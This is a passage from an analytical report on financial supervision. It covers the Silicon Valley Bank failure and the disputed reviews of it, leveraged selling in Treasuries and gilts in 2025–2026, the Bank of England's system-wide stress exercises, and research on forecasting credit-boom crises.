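The bank's customers were a closely connected group of companies that shared the same investors, so their decisions about withdrawing money were far from independent. The Federal Reserve described their withdrawals as coordinated. A bank with the same share of uninsured deposits but with unrelated customers in different industries would probably have had more time to respond.

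SVB was also unprepared to borrow from the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. It had not tested its access in 2022 and had too little collateral ready. The Federal Reserve concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

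### What supervisors recorded, and when

Until early 2021 the Federal Reserve supervised SVB as a regional bank, with about eight people. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). Every year from 2017 to 2021 they gave SVB a 1 for liquidity (its ability to raise cash) and a 2 for everything else. One of their usual measures counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as stable "core" deposits. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly.

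The examiners noticed problems with how SVB managed interest rate risk. They raised these problems after the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but only in written advice or spoken comments. They did not at first issue a formal finding, which would have required the bank to correct the problems.

In February 2021, SVB moved into the supervisory group for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. A new, larger team took over its supervision and inherited its good ratings. In November the team issued six findings on liquidity, all concerning what it considered basic failings. But the supervisors left the rating unchanged, partly because SVB had received a satisfactory one in July and a change so soon might look unreasonable.

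Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve Board had approved SVB's purchase of Boston Private, a bank with many wealthy, uninsured depositors of its own. Rosengren and Comati consider this a missed opportunity, because the Board could have required a thorough liquidity stress test as a condition of approval.

In May 2022, supervisors issued three findings on governance and told the bank that its risk management was "not effective". From July, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. This broke a regulation and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The bank's managers then switched to milder assumptions in the test.

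Supervisors first downgraded SVB in August 2022. They lowered the ratings for management and for the bank as a whole to 3, "less than satisfactory", but lowered liquidity only from 1 to 2. Staff in Washington had given the supervisory team an extra six months to complete one set of ratings. In November the team issued a finding that SVB's interest rate models were unreliable, and planned another downgrade.

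On 14 February 2023, staff gave the Board a presentation on rising interest rates that named SVB as a bank with "significant safety and soundness risks". Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement under which SVB would fix its problems. The draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed. SVB then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

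The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review concluded that supervisors underestimated the danger and were slow to act on the problems they did see. The slow response seems more important, at least from the middle of 2022. By then supervisors knew about the deposits, the falling bond prices and the failed liquidity tests, and they had the legal power to intervene, but they mostly gathered more evidence.

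Rosengren and Comati argue that supervisors failed much earlier. For ten years, SVB's share of uninsured deposits had been close to the 99th percentile among regional banks. They argue that US supervisors act when losses appear, not when a bank takes the risk that will cause them. Before 2022, SVB could have bought shorter-dated bonds and looked for insured deposits at a modest cost to profits. Once rates had risen, reducing the risk meant selling bonds at a loss, which set off the run. A tougher letter in late 2022 might therefore have come too late.

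### The speed of the run and the danger to other banks

Supervisors had seen that SVB's depositors could withdraw their money, but not how quickly. Federal Reserve analysts had warned about rising interest rates and falling deposits across the industry, but their work did not cover how depositors' behaviour was changing or what this meant for a bank that might need emergency cash.

Social media's role is disputed. California's regulator included digital banking and social media in its findings, according to beSpacific's *CA DFPI Announces Results from Review of the Supervision and Closure*. The economist J. Anthony Cookson, whose 2023 working paper linked Twitter activity to the run, told Kiplinger (*Did Tweets Help Crash Silicon Valley Bank?*) that the effect was mostly confined to banks whose deposits were already risky.

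A 2026 analysis by the consulting firm Charles River Associates found no evidence that social media started or sped up the run. It found that 96 per cent of the social media discussion came after the failure had become inevitable. This is a useful check on the popular story that social media drove the run, but the figure depends on when the failure is judged to have become inevitable. A count of posts also leaves out phone calls and private messages, which may matter more among investors who know each other.

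The danger that SVB's failure posed to other banks was a bigger surprise. The 2019 rules sorted large banks into four categories and placed SVB in the least strict, on the assumption that such a bank could fail without much harm to the rest of the system. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, admitted in April 2023 that the consequences were "not contemplated" by that framework, as San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank* reported.

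Regulators closed Signature Bank the same weekend, and First Republic failed later that spring. On 12 March the authorities promised to protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against the face value of their bonds instead of the market price, so that they could meet withdrawals without selling the bonds at a loss.

The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said there would have been contagion without these steps. First Republic's failure even after the rescue makes his claim more believable, though officials who have just ordered a rescue are bound to think it was necessary.

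The Federal Reserve's review is of little help on the wider question because it covered risks to individual firms and left out the Federal Reserve's own work on financial stability. It also stopped at 8 March (Federal Reserve, 2023, preface), so it does not examine how the panic spread.

### The stress tests that applied to SVB

SVB had never taken part in the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but under the transition rules its first test would have been in 2024. It was also not yet subject to two standard liquidity requirements. From July 2022 it had to run its own liquidity stress tests, which it failed.

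An earlier Federal Reserve stress test might not have revealed SVB's exposure to rising interest rates. The main scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. The 2023 scenario was another recession with falling rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The Federal Reserve also tested a shock with higher rates that year, but only on the trading books of the very largest banks.

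Rosengren and Comati think that any stress test with much higher rates would have forced SVB to change. This may be too optimistic about capital tests, because most of SVB's bonds were classified as held-to-maturity, and losses on those would not have reduced its capital even under the stricter rules from before 2019. A test could have shown the danger only if it assumed that depositors left and the bank had to sell its bonds. The UK test of 2018 had likewise left out the effect of forced sales on gilt prices.

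### What outsiders could have known

SVB had disclosed its losses, although the largest part was in a note to its accounts. The FDIC had also reported unrealised losses on US banks' securities of about $690 billion for the third quarter of 2022 and $620 billion for the fourth. Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, repeated the second figure in a speech on 6 March 2023, four days before SVB closed.

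These totals showed that the system was vulnerable to withdrawals, but not which banks would have to sell. Within days of the failure, the economists Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru tried to identify them. They estimated that US banks' assets, including loans, were worth about $2 trillion less than their books showed. About one bank in ten had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, but only one in a hundred relied more heavily on uninsured funding. If half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn, almost 190 banks might have been unable to repay their insured depositors in full.

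That estimate describes what could have happened under a severe assumption, and far fewer banks failed. It still shows how a monitor could have narrowed its search. A list based on bond losses alone would have included hundreds of banks, most of which survived. Also accounting for uninsured deposits would have moved SVB close to the top, and both figures were available before March 2023.

Other outside checks did not help much. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a minority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, points out that the auditor KPMG approved the accounts of SVB, Signature and First Republic weeks or days before the banks failed. Credit ratings and estimates from standard models of bank default changed only after the losses had happened. SVB's share price fell from November 2021, but this was an ambiguous warning because the shares of many technology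 companies fell too.

### The dispute over causes

Almost everyone blames the bank's managers first. Barr called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review. Opinions differ on why the authorities did not stop it.

Barr's review partly blamed the loosening of rules in 2018 and 2019. Congress had raised the threshold for stricter standards in 2018, after lobbying by regional banks. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had told senators about the "low risk profile of our activities and business model". The Federal Reserve then raised its own threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

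Under the old rules SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. Its regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower in December. Both would have put pressure on the managers earlier. But no ordinary liquidity buffer covers the loss of 85 per cent of deposits in two days, and according to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

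The review also argued that supervisory culture played a part. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 supervisors dropped a planned agreement with SVB on its information technology because they expected that policymakers would not pursue it. No written policy required any of this, and the review acknowledged that the culture's effect was hard to judge.

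Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair in 2025, disputed this account. She had complained in 2023 that Barr's review was "the product of one board member" (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). In 2026 she hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct a new review, and she announced its first results in September (Bowman 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*).

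Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a longstanding fear of acting without certainty and to confusion over who could decide. It did not blame the 2018 changes or any instruction from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who left the post in October 2021, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

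The two reviews contradict each other less than the politics around them suggests. Starling's conclusion concerns why supervisors were slow, so it does not refute the calculation that SVB would have needed more liquid assets under the old rules. Even without an instruction from Quarles, staff could still have changed their view of what their superiors wanted. Fear of acting without certainty and a higher burden of proof may even describe the same behaviour.

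Both reviews had conflicts of interest. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first, about their own institution, in under seven weeks. Bowman, who commissioned the second, had voted for the 2019 changes, and Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles, according to a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part (American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Barr's review has the clear advantage that the Federal Reserve released many of the confidential documents behind it, whereas it announced Starling's findings without the full report.

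The American Action Forum, a research group that favours lighter regulation, took a third view, arguing that inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases mattered more than the 2018 law. The rate increases did trigger the failure. But every US bank faced them and very few failed, so they cannot explain why SVB was so vulnerable.

### Changes in supervision since

The first reforms were meant to make supervisors act faster. In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (September 2023), the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General recommended that staff give proper weight to risks that had not yet caused losses. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described his own steps in a February 2024 speech, *Supervision with speed, force, and agility* (Barr, 2024).

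Under Bowman, the Federal Reserve took a different approach in October 2025, telling supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and act on them early (Aiken and Williams, 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). It expanded this guidance in April 2026. Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings SVB had received since 2019 dealt with its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*.

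That is hard to reconcile with the six liquidity findings of November 2021 and the interest rate finding a year later. She may mean that those findings criticised the bank's planning and models rather than the size of its bet. If so, she has a point, because a bank can improve its models while holding the same bonds.

Other parts of the programme look less suited to the problem. Supervisors are reviewing open findings and turning the less serious ones into non-binding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). SVB's examiners had raised interest rate risk for years as observations of this kind, and the bank had not fixed it. The Federal Reserve also aimed to cut its supervision staff in Washington by 30 per cent (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Barr warned in November 2025 of "growing pressures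 to weaken supervision", Newswav reported.

After Starling's findings, Bowman introduced monthly reports that let examiners raise concerns directly with senior officials. Seru, who helped estimate how many banks were exposed in 2023, writes in *AI and Improving the Supervision of Banks* that a wider reorganisation would reduce the number of committees and put five regional heads in charge of supervision.

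Seru supports the plan but doubts that it changes supervisors' incentives. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong may face criticism from the bank and from politicians, while one who waits may find that the problem goes away or that nobody can later say whose fault it was. He proposes using AI to flag when a bank's risks have worsened and requiring supervisors who then choose to wait to explain why. He also wants the Federal Reserve to protect staff who make reasonable decisions that prove mistaken.

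Rosengren and Comati compared banks with $10 billion to $250 billion of assets just before SVB failed and again in 2025. Many of the banks with the highest shares of uninsured deposits were the same in both periods, as were many of those with the most held-to-maturity bonds. No bank in 2025 combined uninsured deposits and held-to-maturity bonds as SVB had.

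## What the four failures share, and how they differ from shocks the system absorbed

Supervisors knew more about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed than any authority had known before the other three shocks, so missing information cannot fully explain what went wrong between 2020 and 2023. The table applies the same four questions to each episode.

| | On record beforehand | Who held the data | Shock tested | Who could act |
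|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash for cash, 2020 | Runs on money market funds, in detail; hedge fund leverage, in general terms | Several agencies, each with a part; almost nobody for repos agreed directly between two parties | Severe shocks to banks; no mass sale of government bonds | The SEC for money market funds; nobody for all the sellers |
| Archegos, 2021 | The general problem, since 1998 | Each bank for its own share; the Bank of England for almost half | Market-wide falls at Credit Suisse; no fall limited to a few shares | The banks, and the supervisors of those banks |
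| Gilt crisis, 2022 | The investors, the asset and the type of borrowing, in 2018 | The Bank of England, in part; nobody for how fast schemes could pay | A rise of 100 basis points, without repo or pooled funds | Several regulators, each over a part |
| SVB, 2023 | Most of it, in supervisors' own findings | The Federal Reserve | Liquidity tests that SVB ran and failed; no Federal Reserve stress test | The Federal Reserve and California's regulator |

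### How each weakness got through

Someone had described at least part of each of these weaknesses before it did any damage. Only the breadth of the selling in March 2020 and the speed of the run on SVB seem to have surprised everyone.

Complete data would probably not have prevented the dash for cash. It would have shown how large the basis trade was and, in March, who was selling. But companies and foreign governments would still have wanted dollars in a pandemic, and hedge funds sold because of their own risk limits, which position records don't include. With better data, the Federal Reserve might have started its purchases a few days sooner, or regulators might have limited leverage earlier.

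The Bank of England saw the weakness in British pension funds in 2018 but underestimated it. Full figures on repo and pooled funds would have raised its estimate of the margin calls, and a higher estimate might have justified larger buffers. The Bank would still have had to test the effect of the funds' own sales and how fast small schemes could pay.

Each bank could see only its own trades with Archegos, so Archegos is the best case for collecting more data. If every bank had known the total, the more cautious ones would probably have demanded more margin or done less business, and Archegos would have been smaller when it failed. Credit Suisse might still have lost a lot of money, because it ignored warnings in its own figures.

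At SVB, supervisors saw the weakness and did not act in time. More data would have changed very little.

A monitor that only collected complete data on banks would clearly have made a difference in one of these four cases and possibly in another. A monitor that only collected complete data on AI companies might be similarly limited.

In all four cases, supervisors lacked a good estimate of what would happen when many people did the same thing at once. A money market fund can pay ordinary withdrawals, an LDI fund can sell some gilts, and a bank can sell the shares it holds against one client's swaps. Plans that relied on these steps failed because everyone needed to take them in the same week. Tests at the time mostly covered one firm or one sector and took market prices as given.

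The cases differ in what people were selling. Archegos's banks sold shares in a handful of companies, and the damage stayed mostly with those banks. In the other three episodes, the assets that lost value included government or government-backed bonds, which firms rely on as a source of cash, and the authorities had to step in. Wilkins concludes from both the gilt crisis and SVB that even a bond sure to be repaid can lose value when rates rise.

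### What a list of failures leaves out

These four episodes are on the list because they surprised people. A monitor that misses four shocks out of five and a monitor that misses four out of a hundred would both produce a list of four failures, so the list cannot show how often monitoring works. Estimating that also requires looking at shocks the system absorbed.

The comparison cases are not a random sample either. They include only stresses large enough for officials to write about, and they leave out any danger that supervisors removed before it caused stress. But they can still be compared with the failures, because they involve the same markets and many of the same kinds of investor.

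### Treasuries and gilts in April 2025

On 2 April 2025 the US government announced tariffs much higher than investors had expected. Shares and Treasury yields fell, as they usually do when investors move into safer assets. A few days later longer-term yields rose sharply, much as they had in March 2020. By 11 April they were about 30 basis points above their 2 April level, according to *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions* by Perli (2025), who manages the Federal Reserve's bond portfolio.

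He attributes part of the rise to hedge funds and other leveraged investors leaving the swap spread trade. An investor in this trade buys long-dated Treasuries with money borrowed through repo and enters an interest rate swap, paying a fixed rate and receiving a floating one. If all interest rates rise together, the gain on the swap roughly offsets the loss on the bonds, so the trade is mainly a bet that Treasury yields will fall relative to swap rates. Many investors had made this bet because they expected looser regulation to increase banks' demand for Treasuries.

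After the tariff announcement, the gap moved against them. Suppose a fund has $5 million of capital and holds $100 million of bonds with a duration of 15. If Treasury yields rise by 20 basis points more than swap rates, the fund loses about $3 million, or three-fifths of its capital, even though it had hedged against a general rise in rates. Investors in this position closed their trades quickly, which required selling long-dated Treasuries.

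The larger basis trade stayed in place. Leveraged funds had sold about $1 trillion of Treasury futures by March 2025, compared with $660 billion in February 2020 (a rough guide to the trade's size, because funds also sell futures for other reasons). The price gap that the trade exploits hardly moved, whereas it had jumped by about 100 basis points in March 2020. Investors can also wait more easily in the basis trade than in the trade on the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates, which have no date by which they must meet. The price of a future and the price of the bond that settles it have to meet within about three months, so a fund that can keep borrowing until then will get its money back.

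Trading did become harder. The volume of orders near the current price of the ten-year Treasury fell to about a quarter of its recent level, compared with about 7 per cent of normal in March 2020. Dealers' activity in Treasuries had already reached a record in the first quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's stability report, cited in *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April* (Yung, 2025). Perli found that trading conditions worsened about as much as the volatility of yields would predict. In March 2020 they had been far worse than volatility alone would predict.

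Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Bank of England made emergency bond purchases. The Federal Reserve had been holding extra morning sessions of its standing repo facility, but it had scheduled these for the end of the quarter, and the last one took place on the day of the announcement.

Gilts followed a similar course. Breeden (2026) says in *Gilt edged resilience* that conditions in the main government bond markets deteriorated but trading stayed orderly. She adds, "We came close then", and says that conditions could have become worse if the United States had not paused the tariffs. She mentions no distress among LDI funds. A rise of 30 basis points, like the one in Treasuries, should not have caused any, because it would use about an eighth of the 250 basis points that these funds have had to be able to withstand since 2023.

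Perli gives several reasons why April 2025 was milder than March 2020. The shock was smaller, and the government announced a 90-day pause in the tariffs a week later. He puts more weight on the repo market, where investors could still borrow easily at steady rates, and gives some credit to the Federal Reserve's lending facilities.

Repo was cheaper and calmer than in 2020. On 16 March 2020 the gap between two standard repo rates had widened by nearly 60 basis points, compared with about five on 3 April 2025. But hedge funds could still borrow in March 2020, and Kruttli and colleagues attribute the funds' selling to their own risk limits. If that is right, basis traders kept their positions in 2025 mainly because they had lost little. Easy borrowing probably helped keep the price gap stable, but the smaller shock and the pause seem to explain more.

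### Two further stresses in 2026

The conflict that began in the Middle East in late February 2026 was a longer test. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Bond yields rose around the world.

Hedge funds cut their net borrowing in the gilt repo market by £19 billion, or 21 per cent, according to The Trade's *Bank of England continuing with proposals to cap hedge fund leveraging*. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says that this deleveraging amplified moves in gilt yields. But the market handled the volume and repo lending continued, which the report attributes partly to the stronger position of LDI funds and money market funds.

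That explanation is plausible. The LDI funds were the forced sellers in 2022, but in 2026 their buffers were large enough that they did not have to sell alongside the hedge funds. The hedge funds then seem to have rebuilt most of their borrowing. They had cut it by £19 billion, or 21 per cent, which implies about £90 billion before the conflict, and Breeden puts it at £85 billion in late June.

Later in the year the pressure moved to French government bonds, as investors worried about France's public finances and politics. Market participants told the Bank of England that hedge funds had added to the rise in French yields by closing leveraged positions. The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that little of the pressure spread to other markets, and that the cost of trading gilts stayed within its historical range.

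In both episodes leveraged investors sold into a falling market, which is how a spiral of forced sales starts, but the selling then stopped. These episodes are better evidence of resilience than April 2025, when the shock was ended after a week. The Middle East shock lasted longer. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum only in June, and the Bank says the conflict was still disrupting energy markets in November.

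### Why no British bank failed like SVB

British banks faced much the same rise in interest rates as American ones. The Bank of England raised its rate by 5.15 percentage points between November 2021 and August 2023. No British bank failed because of bond losses as SVB did, and Wilkins gives three main reasons.

All British banks must hold capital against the risk that higher interest rates will reduce the value of their long-term bonds and loans. SVB could leave even the losses on its available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital.

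They are also all subject to the two international liquidity standards that did not apply to SVB. One requires enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Wilkins cites an estimate that SVB had only 75 per cent of what that standard would have required at the end of 2022, a much larger shortfall than the Federal Reserve's review calculated. SVB would have passed the other, which concerns stable funding over a longer period.

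Her third reason is that British banks typically keep far fewer bonds in the held-to-maturity category and rely far less on uninsured deposits from a single industry than SVB did.

The type of depositor probably mattered most. Neither liquidity standard would have covered what SVB's customers tried to withdraw in two days. SVB's British subsidiary was subject to British rules, yet the Bank of England decided to sell it three days after the parent closed. That is only one case, and the parent's failure was itself a severe shock, but it suggests that British rules alone could not make such a bank safe.

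The absence of a similar failure in Britain is also weaker evidence for its rules than it looks. Banks like SVB were rare even in the United States, and Britain has far fewer banks, so it might have avoided such a failure under almost any rules.

There is some evidence of foresight, though. The Bank of England's stress tests of banks in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2022–23 included a rise in interest rates, while the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 did not. British supervisors were therefore testing banks for this risk five years before it mattered, at about the time they were underestimating it in pension funds.

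### How the Bank of England tested fifty firms together

The 2018 test checked whether each pension fund or insurer could pay its own margin calls. In June 2023 the Bank started the system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise to find out what would happen if all of them tried to pay at once. Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first of its kind in the world.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts and more than 90 per cent of the leveraged LDI market. Unlike the 2018 test, the exercise included repo and pooled LDI funds.

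The scenario was a sudden geopolitical crisis that lasted ten working days. Gilt yields rose by 115 basis points, slightly less than in the equivalent period of 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 130 basis points, about as much as in the dash for cash. A medium-sized hedge fund defaulted, rating agencies downgraded several governments, including Britain's, and sovereign wealth funds said they would hold less government debt. The Bank gave participants daily figures for around 40 prices and other market measures.

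In the first round, each non-bank calculated its losses and margin calls day by day and told the Bank how it would respond and why. Participating banks described how they would treat these non-bank clients and how many bonds they would be willing to buy. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them up to cover firms that had not taken part, and looked for plans that could not all be carried out together.

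For the second round, the Bank made the scenario more severe where the firms' combined answers implied it would worsen, with corporate bond prices falling further and repo becoming harder to get. The Bank and other regulators also told firms where they had misjudged each other, and asked what they would do differently.

In an example with invented figures, ten funds each plan to meet their margin calls by borrowing an extra £1 billion through repo, and five banks are each willing to lend an extra £400 million. A fund tested alone can pay, and a bank tested alone is safe because it has limited its lending. But together the funds want £10 billion and the banks will lend only £2 billion, so the funds have to find the other £8 billion, perhaps by selling bonds.

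The exercise found a mismatch of this kind. Banks had cash to lend but worried that borrowers might not repay, so they tightened their terms and generally refused to lend more at the start of the shock. Many non-banks had been counting on those loans. In *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank, Foulger (2024) explains that actions that are rational for each firm can together create a risk.

Non-banks faced margin calls totalling about £94 billion, almost all of them on pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers. They met most of their need for cash by pledging bonds they already owned. Money market funds lost up to 8 or 9 per cent of their assets to withdrawals, compared with about 11 per cent across the sector in March 2020. Sales and purchases of gilts were roughly in balance, although the Bank warned that further sales would soon have exhausted dealers' willingness to buy.

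The trouble appeared in corporate bonds instead. LDI funds asked pension schemes for new money to rebuild their buffers, and the schemes sold corporate bonds to raise it. Other investors wanted to sell at the same time, dealers would buy only a limited amount, and investors looking for bargains were slow to buy. The Bank called the result a "jump to illiquidity".

Some of this selling happened because LDI funds now hold larger buffers, the remedy for the 2022 crisis. The buffers protect the gilt market, but pension schemes have to refill them, and the exercise showed which market might suffer when they do. In 2022 some schemes raised cash by selling foreign assets, though Pensions Expert points out that this was less of an option in the scenario because the shock was global. A test of LDI funds alone would have shown that they received their money, but not how the schemes raised it.

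The good result for gilts deserves less weight. A rise of 115 basis points in gilt yields was unlikely to overwhelm funds required to withstand 250. The firms also planned their actions without the pressure of a real crisis, and the Bank adjusted prices only once to reflect those actions, so the test may have stopped before a full spiral of sales and falling prices could develop. Smaller firms, which had the most trouble finding cash in 2022, were under-represented.

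The result was also soon out of date. The exercise used positions from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By the time the Bank published its report in November 2024, they had become large net borrowers. According to Breeden, the same scenario with their new level of borrowing could add £5 billion of gilt sales, more than doubling the sales in the original exercise and using up all of dealers' capacity to buy.

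### The second exercise, on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, covering private credit and private equity (funds that buy whole companies). Its *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* explains that these markets have grown significantly over two decades and have not been through an economy-wide stress at their current size. This time the Bank is testing the sector before a crisis.

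The scenario covers five years instead of ten days, because the main danger is that companies cannot refinance their loans. Shares fall by 35 per cent, inflation reaches 7 per cent and the British economy shrinks by 4 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). As in the first exercise, there are two rounds. The 46 participants see a summary of the others' choices and can then change their own plans (Trading Center, *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato*, 2026). The exercise tests whether lenders who each sensibly cut back would together leave sound companies without credit.

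The Bank of England does not regulate private equity funds and cannot force them to take part in its private markets stress test, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*. Large managers such as Apollo and Blackstone agreed to join. Voluntary participation may bias the results, since a firm with something to hide has a reason to decline.

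A House of Lords committee warned in January 2026 that there was too little data on the sector, and wanted the Bank to move faster. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* reports that the Bank kept to its timetable. In mid-November the Bank was close to publishing the stress test's interim results, and the final report is due in early 2027.

### What the calm outcomes are evidence of

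A market may stay calm because supervisors saw a danger coming, because firms held larger buffers, because the shock was mild, or because investors expected a rescue. These explanations overlap. LDI funds hold larger buffers because regulators insisted on them, but only after the 2022 crisis. The funds' success in 2026 therefore shows that supervisors learned from that crisis, not that they predicted anything.

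A warning counts as foresight only if it came before the stress, identified the weakness and led some firm to change what it does. British banks' interest rate tests meet the first two conditions, and probably the third. The first system-wide exercise meets the first two. Its 2024 warning was that heavier repo borrowing would make hedge funds more likely to sell gilts in a crisis, and in 2026 hedge funds cut their positions and amplified the fall. But no new limit on their leverage was in force by then, so the warning does not explain why the market held.

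The effect of buffers is easier to measure because their size always varies across funds when a shock arrives. If buffers explain the calm of 2025 and 2026, funds with smaller buffers should have sold more than those with larger ones, much as the firms with the largest positions sold the most in 2022. If both groups sold little, the shock was probably too small to test either group.

Perli and Breeden both judge the size of the shock by comparing trading conditions with volatility. This comparison shows whether dealers and other buyers kept trading, and clearly separates March 2020 from April 2025. It is worse at distinguishing a mild shock from a severe one that buffers contained, because forced selling also raises volatility. Comparing the affected bonds with similar ones that leveraged investors rarely hold would be fairer, since the same news would move both.

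The hardest explanation to rule out is that investors expect a rescue. After 2020 and 2022, they have good reason to expect central banks to buy government bonds if the market stops working, and that belief can steady prices without any purchase, as the promise to buy corporate bonds did in March 2020. One sign of this belief would be lenders asking for very little protection. Breeden says that half of the haircuts on gilt repos agreed directly between two parties are routinely zero, and that zero is common for hedge funds. But she attributes this partly to banks competing for business and partly to banks considering a client's whole portfolio, so low haircuts do not prove that lenders are counting on the Bank. Stronger evidence would be lenders asking for less protection on bonds that a central bank has rescued than on equally safe bonds that it has not.

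The best-supported explanation for why the system absorbed the April 2025 shock is that the shock was mild and tariffs were paused. British banks held up in 2023 mainly because they had different depositors, though stricter rules helped somewhat. Larger buffers probably helped in 2026, when the strain lasted for months. Only the bank stress tests offer much evidence that a monitor spotted a danger early and that firms were safer as a result.

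Hedge fund borrowing against gilts is now a weakness that supervisors have described, measured and tested. Breeden cites one estimate that hedge funds account for as much as 60 per cent of gilt trading. In 2025 the Bank published a discussion paper on requiring minimum haircuts and moving more repo through clearing houses. It was still asking the industry for views in July 2026, and Breeden expected the changes to take "years, not months".

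## How far a financial crisis can be forecast

New limits on hedge fund borrowing will help only if they take effect before the next crisis, and economists disagree about whether anyone can judge how soon that will be. Timothy Geithner, who became US Treasury Secretary in 2009, wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". His predecessor, Hank Paulson, believed that nobody could predict the cause, timing or severity of a crisis. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) cites both men and presents the best evidence that they were wrong.

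### Credit booms as a warning

Forecasters have done best with crises that follow a credit boom. In good years lenders become more willing to lend, and borrowers use the money to buy houses or shares. Prices rise, which makes the borrowers look richer and safer, so lenders offer them more. When prices fall, many borrowers cannot repay and the lenders take the losses.

A common measure of such booms is the credit-to-GDP gap, which Drehmann (2014) defines as the difference between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-term trend. A country with private debt of 150 per cent of GDP and a trend of 142 per cent has a gap of 8 percentage points. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann of the Bank for International Settlements combined this gap with similar gaps for asset prices. In one version, they signalled danger when the credit gap was more than 6 percentage points and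 either property prices were more than 25 per cent above trend or share prices were more than 60 per cent above trend. They calculated each trend using only data that would have been available at the time.

Across 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, three versions of the method each signalled 9 or 10 of the 13 crises in the three years before they began. The more meaningful test was 2004 to 2008, when the version without property prices gave no warning. With property prices and the lowest thresholds, the method signalled four of the seven crises in which large banks failed or needed public capital. With the highest thresholds, it signalled only the American crisis, and only on one of the house price indices. The method missed the crises in Germany and the Netherlands, where banks lost money on foreign assets while domestic borrowing looked normal.

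Even this was not quite a forecast, because Borio and Drehmann published in March 2009 and added property prices after the crash had shown how much they mattered. Their earlier work had recognised this but lacked the data. Researchers have since tried to improve the measure. *Measuring the Credit Gap* concludes that simple five-year growth in the credit ratio predicts crises more reliably than the ratio's distance from a filtered trend. Aldasoro (2018) gets better results by adding property prices and the share of income that borrowers spend on their debts.

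Greenwood and colleagues used a larger sample, covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They count a crisis when bank shares fall by more than 30 per cent and many banks fail, or when banks suffer a panic over their short-term funding. There were 50 such crises, which began in 4 per cent of country-years (one country in one year).

A country is in the "red zone" if, over three years, its credit growth is in the top fifth of the sample and its asset price growth is in the top third. For businesses, this means that debt has risen by about 9 percentage points of GDP or more and share prices have risen by at least 30 per cent after inflation. For households, the measures are household debt and house prices. The table shows how often a crisis followed each signal within three years, and how many of the crises each signal preceded.

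| Signal | Signals followed by a crisis | Crises preceded by the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Household red zone | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Either | 36 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Both at once | 79 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Either, with looser thresholds | 20 per cent | 82 per cent |

In normal times the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7 per cent. Rapid credit growth is a strong signal only when prices are also booming. When business credit grew fast but share prices did not, a crisis followed less than 20 per cent of the time.

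The method can also detect some of the risk from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in it. Taking that into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37 per cent, and Germany had a crisis in 2008.

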